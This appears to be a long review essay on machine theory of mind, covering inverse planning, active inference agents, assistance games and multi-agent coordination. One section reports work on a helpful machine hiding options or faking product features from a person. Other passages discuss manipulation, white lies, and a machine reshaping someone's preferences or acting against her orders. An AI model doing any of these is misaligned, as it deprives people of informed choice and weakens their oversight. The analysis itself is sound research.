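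The more he wants Mexican food, the less confident he needs to be that the Mexican truck is there. Suppose Korean food is worth 3 to him, Mexican food is worth m, and walking each way subtracts 1. If he goes to look and the truck is there, he gets m − 1. If not, he comes back for Korean food and gets 3 − 2 = 1. Looking is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of finding the truck is greater than 2 / (m − 2), which is one half if m is 6 and one quarter if m is 10. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and expects to find the truck, or strongly prefers it and doubts the truck is there.

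The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at above 0.9 for both desires and beliefs. Simplified versions did worse. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and was particularly poor at matching what people thought he believed.

The second experiment reversed the problem. Participants knew which food the student liked best but couldn't see where the food carts were. They had to work out the carts' positions from how he moved, and the model again closely matched their average judgements. This ability is also useful for a machine, since someone who walks confidently towards a cupboard may know something about its contents that the machine hasn't detected.

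These experiments are strong evidence that people take account of what others can see, and that a model that includes private beliefs describes their judgements better than one that doesn't. They are weaker evidence that the judgements are correct, because the student was an animated figure with no real beliefs to check them against, and the map was small, with few options. The results are also averages over participants, which can be much more regular than any one person's judgement.

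*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that such models should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour, because human values have a rational structure that the usual simple utility functions hide. This might help with the person who never uses the coffee machine. If the model includes the fact that she cares a great deal about the quality of her food, there is some reason to infer that she dislikes machine coffee, even though her route doesn't show whether she does. How much this helps depends on how consistent her values are.

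### When a helpful machine would hide something

A machine that can simulate what a person sees can also choose what she sees. Emmons and colleagues asked whether a machine that shares her reward would ever have a reason to give her less information. They call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but leave her better informed.

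If the machine has no private information, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the machine tries to install software and can switch on a log that shows the result. The installation works half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it, and gets 0. With the log, she can run it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best machine therefore switches on the log, even when it will show that the installation failed.

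Private information changes this. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the machine has information about which ones are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever one she picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires this kind of interference.

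This seems to conflict with the standard result in decision theory that a person deciding alone can't be worse off on average for having more information. But she learns more from the shortened list if she knows how the machine shortened it. Each removal hides an available version, but a policy of removing exactly the incompatible versions lets her infer that the rest are compatible. Emmons and colleagues find that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference when their definition is applied to whole policies instead of single actions. There is also an optimal pair without interfering actions if the machine can send unlimited messages with no penalty, although they doubt that real people and machines will always understand each other well enough for this.

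The machine may also have reason to interfere when it needs to learn what she wants. In another example, a person is choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer has a good graphics processor and only a little about who made its main processor. If neither computer has a good graphics processor, the machine learns only which maker she prefers from her choice. It can make one computer appear to have a good graphics processor, watch which she picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses for her. She could make this interference unnecessary by using her choice as a code for her graphics preference, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible because she and the machine would first have to agree on the code. They prove that the machine doesn't need to interfere if the two can send each other messages freely.

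The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. In this example, one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The machine can show the person a manual that gives the exact values or a summary that says only which option is better. With the summary, she compares an average of 4 with 0 and, if β = 1, gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she gets 3.86, because she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1. The gain from the summary is small, and it depends on the softmax rule. Similarly, the tea drinker who sometimes stops at the coffee machine by mistake does slightly better if nobody points out the coffee machine.

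Emmons and colleagues also examined the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that only the human can see and one that the machine may see. The machine can hide poor products, but doing so also hides the human's information about them. The more private information the machine had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" uses the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the machine's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain without misleading her. If the machine's policy changes between games, she also has to know its starting policy and the rule by which it changes, or at least have a calibrated probability distribution over possible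 policies. Few people know this much about the software they use. A person may falsely believe that the computer on her screen has a good graphics processor, even if the machine is trying to help her. To predict what she will do next, the machine has to simulate that false belief and her assumptions about the machine itself.

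## Artificial agents that model another agent's viewpoint

Researchers have built programs that run small versions of this simulation. Some reuse the agent's own model with the other agent in its place, and some keep a separate model of the other agent. Others infer from recorded behaviour what the person or animal must have believed.

### Scoring a plan from someone else's position

Several of these programs use active inference, in which an agent ranks its plans by expected free energy. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, write this score as the sum of risk and ambiguity. In simplified notation, it is

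G(a) = D_KL[ P(η | a) ‖ P(η) ] + E[ −ln P(o | η) ]

Here η is the hidden state of the world and o is what the agent observes. P(η | a) is the agent's prediction of the state if it takes action a, and P(η) is the distribution of states it prefers. The first term, the risk, measures how far the prediction is from the preferred distribution. The second term, the ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Lower scores are better, and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−G).

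Suppose a person will take whatever is in the cupboard she opens. Her preferred distribution is 90% coffee and 10% tea, and she is 90% sure that the coffee is in the left cupboard.

- If she opens the left cupboard, her prediction matches her preference exactly, so the risk is 0.
- If she opens the right one, the risk is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.76.

If she can see clearly what she has picked up, there is no ambiguity, and she opens the left cupboard 85% of the time. If poor light on the left made her misread the label half the time, the ambiguity there would be ln 2, or 0.69, and she would open the left cupboard only 74% of the time. Unlike an ordinary reward, this score makes a guaranteed coffee slightly worse than a 90% chance of one. The guaranteed coffee has a risk of 0.11 because risk measures the distance from her preferred distribution, not the amount of coffee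 she can expect.

To compute this score for someone else, a machine has to use that person's predictions and preferences instead of its own. The designs differ mainly in where they get these.

### Projecting one's own model

An agent can most easily model another agent by reusing its model of itself. Da Costa and colleagues point out that inference becomes much simpler if the agent assumes "you are like me", because it then needs to know only where the other agent is.

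*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* describes a design of this kind by Matsumura and colleagues, in which agents use their own internal models to imagine each other's situations so that they can pass without colliding. The model's parameters, for moving forward and for mutual repulsion, suit agents that are all trying to get past each other, but they are specific to navigation.

Projection fails when the two agents know or want different things. If the machine saw someone swap the coffee and the tea but the person did not, and the machine is 90% sure that the coffee is now on the right, projection predicts that the person will open the left cupboard 15% of the time instead of the correct 85%. Better eyesight would make this prediction worse, because the machine would be more certain that the coffee had moved.

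### A separate model of the other agent

The agents in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* avoid this error by keeping four sets of beliefs, about their own state, the world, the other agent's state, and what the other agent believes about the world. An agent can predict what the other will see by combining the other's position with its own beliefs about the world, and what the other expects to see by using the other's beliefs about the world instead. In the kitchen, such a machine could predict both that the person will find tea behind the left door and that she expects coffee.

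The agent plans by building a tree of possible futures. Each time step has five stages:

1. The agent uses its model of the other's beliefs and goals to work out how likely the other is to take each action, and how the other's beliefs would then change.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own beliefs about the world and scores its own options.
3. It works out what it would observe after each pair of actions, and what it would then believe.
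4. It does the same for the other agent, using its own picture of the world to predict what the other would see.
5. It passes the scores back up the tree, weighted by how probable each branch is, and chooses an action.

To look further ahead, the program repeats these stages from the end of every branch. If each agent has nine actions, there are 81 possible pairs of actions in one step and 531,441 sequences of pairs in three steps, so the program drops unlikely branches as it goes.

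The score for a pair of actions is

G(a_f, a_o) = E[ −ln P(o_f | C_f) − information gained ] + E[ G at the next step ]

where f is the agent doing the planning, o_f is what it observes, a_o is the other agent's action and C_f is the planning agent's preferences. This form of expected free energy replaces risk and ambiguity with preference and information, and in the well-lit cupboard the two forms give the same numbers. The other agent's preferences, C_o, don't appear in the formula. The planning agent uses them to predict what the other will do, but the other's success adds nothing to the score.

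The researchers tested the design on a three-by-three grid. In the first task, two agents start in opposite corners and must swap places. The shortest route for both goes through the centre, and if they meet there they get stuck permanently. Two ordinary agents both moved to the centre and got stuck. When one agent had a model of the other, it predicted the other's move and took a longer route round the edge, and both reached their corners.

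In the second task, both agents knew that one corner had an apple and that other squares might have one. Two ordinary agents both went for the known apple, and only one got it. An agent that modelled its partner instead went to an uncertain square, found an apple there, and left the known one to its partner.

These results show that the planning method works, but they provide little evidence about whether the separate beliefs were necessary. In the first task, the ordinary agents expected each other to move at random, so each assigned only a 25% probability to the other moving to the centre. Simply assuming that the other agent would take its shortest route would also have prevented the collision. Separate beliefs should matter most when the other agent starts with a false belief, but neither task tested this. The paper illustrates individual runs and leaves statistics over repeated runs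 to future work.

These tasks also differ greatly from an assistance game, in which the machine has to find out the human's goals. The agents in these tasks assumed that they already knew each other's goals.

### Predicting someone and caring about them

An agent that predicts another perfectly may still do nothing for it. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate the two abilities by adding the other agent's score to the formula:

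G_social = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other

The empathy parameter, λ, sets how much weight the agent gives to the other agent's outcomes. At λ = 0 it considers only its own outcomes, and at λ = 1 only the other's. The agent's model of the other has the same structure as its own model, but with adjustable parameters, such as how readily the other cooperates and whether it returns favours. The agent updates these parameters as it watches the other act, so it assumes the other is like itself only in structure.

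They tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In these experiments, the scores are expected points with the sign reversed, plus a term for information about the partner when the agent is learning. Risk and ambiguity therefore play no direct part.

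Suppose the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p. Leaving out the information term, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is then

5λ − p − 1

An agent that expects its partner to defect (p = 0) should therefore cooperate if λ is above 0.2, and one that expects cooperation (p = 1) should cooperate if λ is above 0.4. An agent needs more concern to cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting against one gains 2 points instead of 1 and harms the partner less.

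Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds, with 25 runs for each pairing. The self-interested agent predicted its partner with a fixed formula. The "ToM-only" (theory of mind) agent was also self-interested but learned about its partner from the partner's moves. The empathic agent learned in the same way and had λ = 0.6.

| Pairing | Rounds where both cooperated | Rounds where both defected |
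|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested agents | 0% | 100% |
| Two ToM-only agents | 0% | 96% |
| Two empathic agents | 95% | 0% |

Learning about the partner produced no mutual cooperation without concern for the partner's points. It helped a little near the threshold, raising mutual cooperation from 47% to 53% when the partner had λ = 0.7 and the agent had λ = 0.4.

Planning ahead could help much more, depending on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% of the time when it considered two. Cooperating now would earn cooperation later, so foresight can provide much of the benefit of concern when the partner responds to what the agent does.

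The empathic agent was easy to exploit. Paired with either of the other kinds, it lost by an average of 4.99 points per round out of a possible 5. Against a partner that always defected, its predictions were almost perfect, yet it kept cooperating. This is because at λ = 0.6, cooperating scores better in the formula whatever the partner is likely to do, so a better prediction can't change the choice. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how the partner behaves, but they haven't implemented this.

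They also warn that an agent that predicts others well but has little empathy could use its predictions to manipulate them. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the self-interested agent exploited the empathic one just as fully without learning anything about it.

In these terms, a machine in an assistance game has λ = 1, since the person's reward is its only reward. It has no points of its own to lose, so it can't be exploited in this sense. The Prisoner's Dilemma also avoids the main difficulty of modelling a viewpoint, because both players see every move and know every payoff. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that the game can't be used to test perspective-taking when the players have different information.

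### Recovering a mistaken model from behaviour

A separate model of a person is useful only if it resembles her. One way to build such a model is to assume that her actions make sense to her and work out which beliefs would make them sensible.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) modelled people's beliefs about how their own actions affect the world. A driver who skids on an icy road may have acted sensibly for the road she thought she was on. Standard IRL assumes she knows how the car will respond, so it would have to treat the skid as a random mistake or as something she wanted.

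The method reverses the usual problem. The researchers give people tasks with known rewards and fit the person's beliefs, written as a rule T(s′ | s, a) for what she thinks will happen after each action. These beliefs determine the value she gives to each action:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The method assumes she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, and V(s′) is the value of the next state under that rule. The algorithm searches for the T that makes her recorded actions most probable. Recordings of what happened after each action can't replace this step, because they show how the world works rather than how she thought it worked.

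Observing a person on one task is not enough to infer what she believes her actions do. If she was always trying to reach the same place, the best explanation of her actions may be that she believes every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that her beliefs are close to the truth.

Once the program has her beliefs, it can help her even if her reward is unknown. Suppose she fires a thruster expecting to drift one metre, when she would really drift two. The program infers that she meant to move one metre, then takes the action that comes closest to that.

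Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine landing sites, which served as nine tasks. People usually crashed, and seemed to underestimate gravity. The fitted model had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits this impression. With assistance, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with several statements also rose, on a scale from 1 to 7:

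| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions per minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues say that the improvement gives them confidence in the fitted beliefs. The improvement is good evidence that the assistance helped, but the slower speed could explain much of the benefit, since a player with slow reactions would do better in a slower game even if she understood the physics perfectly. Without a comparison with a game that was simply slower, the study can't show that players held the beliefs in the model.

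The larger limitation is that the method needs tasks with known rewards. In principle it could fit rewards and beliefs together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. Their fitted models also had at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, far fewer than a model of a person's beliefs about a kitchen would need.

Inverse rational control tries to infer both an animal's rewards and its model of the world, which is harder than inferring either alone. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models animals as acting optimally under assumptions about the world that may be wrong. It contrasts this with IRL, which learns rewards but takes the animal's model of the world as known, and with inverse optimal control, which learns the model but takes the rewards as known. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially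 Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movements and to observations that only the animal receives.

Their method starts by training neural networks to act well for every combination of beliefs and rewards in a chosen range. The networks take the combination as an input, so together they stand in for a whole population of agents with different misconceptions and tastes. The method then searches for the member of this population that best matches the recordings:

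1. Start with a guess at the animal's beliefs and rewards.
2. Use the guess to sample sequences of observations and beliefs that the animal might have had, given where it went and what it did.
3. Change the guess to make the recordings more probable, averaged over those samples.
4. Repeat until the guess stops improving.

The second step is a practical version of the sum over unseen observations in the exact likelihood. Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a neuroscience task called "catching fireflies", and report that it recovered the agents' true parameters. Simulation was the right place to start, because nobody knows an animal's true parameters. But the simulated agents were built to be rational and belonged to the population being searched. A real animal might stop short of a target because it has misjudged its speed, or because it thinks the rest of the journey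 is not worth the effort. The recordings may not be enough to tell which, as with the person who never uses the coffee machine.

### Teammates who are guessing about each other

When two people work together, each one's behaviour depends on what she thinks the other is trying to do. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, account for this in IRL. Their method starts with a list of possible reward functions for each team member. From the recordings, it computes what a teammate watching the same actions would have believed at each step about which reward function applied. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on each member separately, and simulates the others according to those changing beliefs.

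The test was a simulated rescue by a medic and an explorer. The medic could treat victims and call for help, while the explorer could only search and help with evacuations. Each evacuation needed both of them in the same place. The researchers recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, using agents with known rewards. They then compared behaviour under the learned rewards with the recordings by adding up the differences in features such as the number of searches.

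| What the learner assumed about the teammate | Difference for the medic | Difference for the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true rewards | 4.52 | 3.06 |
| Inferred, with the true rewards on the list | 7.53 | 2.13 |
| Inferred, without the true rewards on the list | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| Given the opposite of the true rewards | did not converge | did not converge |

Rerunning the true rewards with different random numbers gave 2.38 for the medic and 2.25 for the explorer, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The result in the last row is clearer, because a learner that was wrong about the teammate's goals could not find any stable explanation of the behaviour it was studying. Learning performed adequately without the true rewards on the learner's list, but the list still included reward functions that shared some of the team's aims.

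The learned rewards were much less accurate than the learned behaviour. In the medic's true reward function, evacuating victims had a weight of 0.63 and waiting had 0.03. When the method inferred the explorer's rewards from a list that included the true ones, it gave evacuating victims a weight of 0.26 and waiting 0.23. Taken at face value, these weights would mean that the medic valued waiting almost as much as evacuating victims. Wu and colleagues reasonably reply that different rewards can produce similar behaviour. But the study didn't test whether the learned rewards would work in new situations or use human data.

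### How deep the modelling goes

If a machine models a person who is also modelling the machine, its model of her has to include her model of it. Her model may include the machine's model of her, and so on without end. A first-order model contains what she believes about the world, and a second-order model also contains what she thinks the machine believes.

Every system here limits how deeply agents model each other's beliefs. The agents in the grid world are first-order. They represent what the other agent believes about the apples, but not what that agent thinks they believe. The empathic agents assume their partner responds to how often they have cooperated in the past, not to a deeper model of their thinking. The software includes a second-order version, but Albarracin and colleagues haven't evaluated it. Wu and colleagues reduce what each team member thinks of the others to probabilities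 over a short list of reward functions.

Both Reddy and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues leave out the observer. The player has beliefs about a spacecraft, but not about the program that is interpreting her. This is reasonable while the program only observes. Once it starts to help, she is in effect flying a different spacecraft and may change how she plays, but the method assumes that her beliefs stay fixed. With assistance, players agreed much more strongly that they had improved over time (5.83 versus 3.08 without it), which hints that they did adapt.

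The apple task shows why the number of levels of reasoning matters. The first-order agent expected its partner to take the known apple, so it looked elsewhere. If its partner had been identical, both would have left the known apple alone. A second-order agent would predict this and take the apple. But two second-order agents would each expect the other to stay away, so both would go for it. Adding a level to both agents only changes which mistake they make, so an agent needs to know how deeply its partner reasons. Fisac and colleagues avoided choosing a level in their cooking game by looking for an equilibrium, but that works only if both players settle on the same one.

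### Alignment as evidence under another's model

Da Costa and colleagues propose a definition of alignment based on modelling others. Since an active inference agent's preferences are part of its generative model, they define its well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what happens to it, and harm as the same number with the sign reversed:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

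where d is the information the agent has about its past and present. If a person's model gives a morning with coffee a probability of 0.9 and one without it 0.1, her harm is 0.11 on a morning with coffee and 2.30 on one without.

Being aligned with someone then means behaving as things should according to her model, or, in technical terms, having high evidence under it. A machine would infer her model, predict how much harm she would suffer under each plan, and choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. The risk term would steer it away from outcomes where she is likely to suffer, and the ambiguity term would give it a reason to ask her questions when it can't tell how she is. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

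No experiment has tested the proposal. It requires agents that can learn the structure of another agent's model when it differs from their own, and Da Costa and colleagues say this ability "remains to be developed". The agents in the grid world were given the structure of each other's models in advance.

They also see that the definition is too broad. A rock at rest behaves exactly as a person expects, so it counts as aligned with her although it does nothing to help. Their version of the First Law therefore has the machine act on harm to her. But a machine that follows this law would do whatever it calculated was good for her, even against her explicit orders. They conclude that such a machine should have limited powers to intervene until it understands better than people do what benefits them, which is a very demanding condition.

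Da Costa and colleagues also warn that a competitor could use an accurate model of someone to deceive or manipulate her, and that even a benevolent machine might deceive people for their own good, by telling a white lie, for example.

Their definition also allows a less obvious kind of manipulation. The machine could reduce her harm by bringing her the coffee, or by getting her used to mornings without it. If her model eventually assigned those mornings a probability of 0.9, the harm of going without coffee would fall from 2.30 to 0.11, even though she still had none. In CIRL, θ is fixed, so the machine can't increase its reward by changing what she wants. Real people's preferences change, so a machine built on either theory would need a rule about which changes it may cause.

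Alignment in their sense doesn't require modelling the other agent. The bacteria in a person's gut, for example, are mostly aligned with her, though they presumably have no theory of mind.

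## How two agents come to share a model while pursuing a joint goal

Two agents can model each other well and still choose plans that don't fit together. When a person taps the counter to ask for coffee or tea, it doesn't matter which tap pattern means which drink, as long as both agents use the same code. An optimal CIRL pair settles on a code before play begins. Several researchers have proposed ways for agents to coordinate while they act, by treating each other's movements as evidence about what they are doing together.

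### Two agents and two buttons

Suppose agents A and B are in a room with a red button and a blue button, and they succeed if both press the same one. Each has a belief about which button they will press together. A gives red a probability of 60% and B gives it 45%. Each moves towards the button it thinks more likely, and treats any step the other takes towards red as 3:1 evidence that red is the joint goal.

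1. A moves towards red.
2. B's odds on red were 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Multiplying by 3 gives 2.45, which is a probability of 71%.
3. B now favours red too, and moves towards it.
4. A's odds on red were 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3 gives 4.5, or 82%.

After one more step each, B's probability for red is 88% and A's is 93%. But A has counted B's move as fresh evidence, when it partly reflects A's own influence. If B had moved first, it would have gone towards blue. A's probability for red would then have fallen to 33%, and A would have followed, lowering B's to 21%. The same starting beliefs can therefore lead to agreement on either colour.

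This does no harm if either button works, because the agents only need to agree, but it matters if only one does. Suppose each agent started at even odds and then received a separate hint about which button works, leaving A 60% confident in red and B 45%. Combining the two hints gives odds of 1.5 × 0.82 = 1.23, or 55% for red. The agents are far more confident than that, so their agreement is weak evidence that red is right. A could avoid this overconfidence by working out how B would respond to A's own move. B will follow A to red if it started anywhere above 25%, so A learns little more from B's step than that B started above 25%.

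A person's wishes are closer to the case where only one button works. CIRL assumes that the person knows θ exactly and acts on it. A real person with weak or unsettled wishes might instead follow the machine's lead, and the machine could then assign high probability to a goal that she had only gone along with.

### Simulations with and without a leader

*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates a fuller version of this task with two active inference agents in a maze of 21 squares. The agents start at opposite ends of a central corridor, with the red button on one side of its midpoint and the blue button on the other. Each agent's model has 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 hidden states, which combine its own position, the other agent's position and four possible joint goals (both red, both blue, and the two mismatches). At every step, an agent observes both positions, updates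 its belief about the joint goal, plans for both agents and makes one move of its own.

An agent can reach a button in three moves through the corridor or in five moves round the outside. The model estimates where an agent is heading by comparing its distances to the two buttons. In the corridor these distances are equal until the last move, so the short route doesn't show which button the agent is heading for until then. If the squares are evenly spaced, the first step of the outer route to red favours red by about 1.4:1, and the fourth by 3:1.

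In the leaderless version, both agents start by assigning a 50% probability to "both red" and 50% to "both blue". They learn at the end of each trial whether they succeeded, and carry their beliefs over to the next. Maisto and colleagues capped these beliefs at 70% so that the agents could still change their minds. Over 100 runs, the pairs often failed at first but soon settled on a colour, after which their success was nearly perfect. Their beliefs were identical at the start, moved apart as they considered different goals, and then came back together. Starting with identical beliefs didn't help, because two agents who each pick a colour at random match only half the time.

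In a longer run of 100 trials, the researchers occasionally switched one agent's belief to the opposite colour. The pair usually agreed again within a few trials. An agent with a weak belief tended to follow its partner, while two agents with strong and opposite beliefs each went to their own button and failed.

Maisto and colleagues tested whether the agents could learn from success and failure alone by removing the information that an agent's position gives about its goal. Success fell drastically and the agents kept switching between colours. This is good evidence that the agents in this model coordinated mainly by reading each other's movements, although the researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to feedback about success and failure might have improved the result.

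In the other version, one agent (the leader) knows that only red will count, and the follower doesn't. Across 100 runs, the leader strongly favoured the longer outer route during the first five trials, but favoured the short one by the tenth. In the illustrated run of 30 trials, the pair failed twice and then succeeded every time.

The leader behaves like a person who gives up some reward to teach a machine, but its incentive comes from expected free energy, which favours plans that reduce uncertainty. The leader is uncertain about the *joint* goal, which includes what the follower will do. It initially assigns 50% probability to each of "both red" and "I press red and the other presses blue", an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69. Taking the outer route reduces that uncertainty. When the researchers removed the uncertainty term from the score, the leader took the outer route significantly less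 often and the pair's success improved more slowly.

Maisto and colleagues compare this with Pezzulo and Dindo's *What should I do next?* (2011), which used the same kind of maze. They report that people in that study usually took the short route only when they thought their partner had very little uncertainty left, and the simulated leader shows the same pattern. The similarity is encouraging, but matching the shape of one curve is a weak test, and no people took part in the 2022 experiments.

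The agents also started with the same map and the same list of four goals, and they received each other's positions and actions directly. They only had to align their beliefs about which goal applied. The simulations therefore show how agents can come to share a belief within a model, which is much easier than coming to share the model itself.

### Reading a partner and sharing a goal

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, tested separately what agents gain from modelling a partner and from having the same goal. Two simulated agents live on a ring of 60 cells without knowing their positions. Each looks for food with a one-bit sensor. The strong agent's sensor has a maximum detection probability of 0.99, and the weak agent's has 0.05. Both agents want one shared target, and each also has a private target.

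The weak agent can make up for its poor sensor by watching how far away the strong agent is and which way it last moved. Suppose the shared target is at cell 30 and the strong agent's private target is at cell 15. If the strong agent has stopped moving, it is probably at one of the two. A weak agent ten cells further along would then be at cell 40 or cell 25. If the strong agent wants only the shared target, the weak agent can conclude that its own position is cell 40.

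The researchers ran four versions of the model 180 times each. "Theory of mind" here means that the weak agent used its partner's behaviour to locate itself, and "goal alignment" means that both agents ignored their private targets.

| Version | Weak agent's performance | Group's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Slow and inaccurate | Poor |
| Theory of mind only | Faster | No apparent improvement |
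| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind only | Better |
| Both | Clearly better | Best |

Understanding a partner helped the individual but not the group, because the agents still went to private targets about as often as before. Aligning their goals did improve the group's score, but partly because of how that score is defined. It depends on how close the agents are to the food that the group as a whole is meant to find, so removing the private targets was almost bound to raise it. The researchers also aligned the goals by switching off the private ones, rather than leaving the agents to work out a common goal, and each agent already knew what its partner wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues concede that this step may seem "quite artificial".

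They also warn that too much theory of mind could lead to "the blind leading the blind", where a weak agent copies a partner who is confident but wrong. This follows from their equations, in which each agent's belief about itself feeds into its belief about the other and back again. A and B had the same problem with the buttons. The reported runs don't demonstrate this problem, though. The weak agent gave its partner a weight of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising this to 0.5 produced a similar pattern of results.

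### Reasoning as "we"

A and B each asked what the other was going to do. In the "Imagined We" account, each agent instead asks what *we* are going to do, as if a single mind controlled both bodies. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) writes this mind, in simplified notation, as

P(b, d, i) = P(b) · P(d) · P(i | b, d)

where b is what "we" believe, d is what "we" want and i is what "we" intend to do, given those beliefs and desires. No such mind exists. Each agent imagines its own version, and the agents cooperate well only as long as their versions match.

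The agents' versions of the shared model stay aligned because both agents update them from the same public actions. Suppose two hunters can catch either of two equally good targets, but only if they chase the same one. Each hunter starts by giving each target a 50% probability of being the one "we" intend to chase. One hunter then happens to step towards the left-hand target. If both hunters treat this as 3:1 evidence that "we" intend to chase that target, both raise its probability to 75%, including the hunter who took the step. Their next steps will probably be to the left as well, which turns a random movement into a plan. Tang, Stacy and colleagues (2020) call this bootstrapping in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, and found that agents in a simulated hunting task could reliably reach a joint intention this way from a random start.

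The hunters are seeing the effects of their own influence even more directly than A and B did. This helps the hunters because they are deciding on a target, and there is no fact about which target is right.

*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) tested the account with people. Participants played a hunting game in which the team had to choose one of several targets and stick to it. The study compared them with simulated Imagined We agents and with agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning to maximise a shared reward. The people and the Imagined We agents maintained high team performance, but the reward-sharing agents' teamwork broke down as the number of targets grew.

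This result is relevant to CIRL, where the players also share a reward. It shows that learners who share a reward may fail to find the coordinated solution, not that a shared reward is the wrong objective. It also doesn't prove that people imagine a joint mind, since other ways of staying committed to a target could produce the same behaviour.

People are also good at working out who is doing what in a team. *Too many cooks* (2020) describes agents that infer from each other's actions which part of a job each has taken on, then decide whether to help with it or do something else. The method reproduced some of the detail in people's judgements about who was doing which part, without training on human data. When two agents work on the same part together, however, neither can tell when its own share is finished, a limitation that matters for longer tasks.

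The Imagined We account can also cover signals. Stacy, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"*, treat a signal as an action that "we" would choose only if it were useful to both parties. This assumption narrows what an ambiguous gesture can mean. If two colleagues are making coffee and one points at a cupboard, the one pointing probably means that something in there will help with the coffee. The researchers applied the model to two existing behavioural studies, and it outperformed several simpler models in their own simulations.

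### What communication is for

Researchers who use active inference disagree about why people communicate, and so about how much two people need to share.

Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020), in *A World Unto Itself*, hold that cooperative communication serves to align mental states. They propose that evolution has given humans a prior belief that other people's minds are like their own. In active inference, such a belief also works as a preference, so people act in ways that produce evidence for it, mainly by communicating. Their best evidence comes from infants, who begin pointing things out to others at 9 to 12 months. Infants in experiments seem to have wanted the shared attention itself, since they were dissatisfied when an adult ignored their pointing, failed to share their emotion or didn't look back and forth between them and the object.

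On this account, how much people need to say depends on what they already share. Someone who grew up hearing about Santa Claus needs to hear only the name, while someone who didn't may need to be told about a jolly old man in a red suit who brings presents.

*From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) gives a mathematical form to the expectation that two minds will match. Let z_i and z_j be the hidden states of two agents who can't see into each other, such as what each is attending to. The model's prior over the pair is

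log p(z_i, z_j) = log p_i(z_i) + log p_j(z_j) + V(z_i, z_j)

The last term, V, measures how much more probable the pair is than it would be if the agents were independent. Suppose each agent attends to the red button half of the time. If they were independent, both would attend to red 25% of the time. If the prior probability of this is 40% instead, V is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Each mismatch then has a prior probability of 10%, so its V is ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92. An agent with this prior needs less evidence to conclude that its partner is looking at the same thing. The formula makes the idea precise, but it isn't evidence that people have such a prior.

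Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, reply that communication serves to steer the joint activity and often produces alignment as a by-product. When two people carry a couch, they need to agree on where it is going, but one has to walk forwards while the other walks backwards. If they expected the same movements, they would drop it. Vasil and colleagues could answer that the carriers share a higher-level plan that gives them different roles. Tison and Poirier accept this, but argue that once the plan is in place, a remark like "go forward, not backward" coordinates the roles and needn't align anything.

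Orders are another difficulty for the alignment view. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes wants the shoes tied, so she isn't satisfied if he merely wants to tie them. If he tries and can't, she does it herself.

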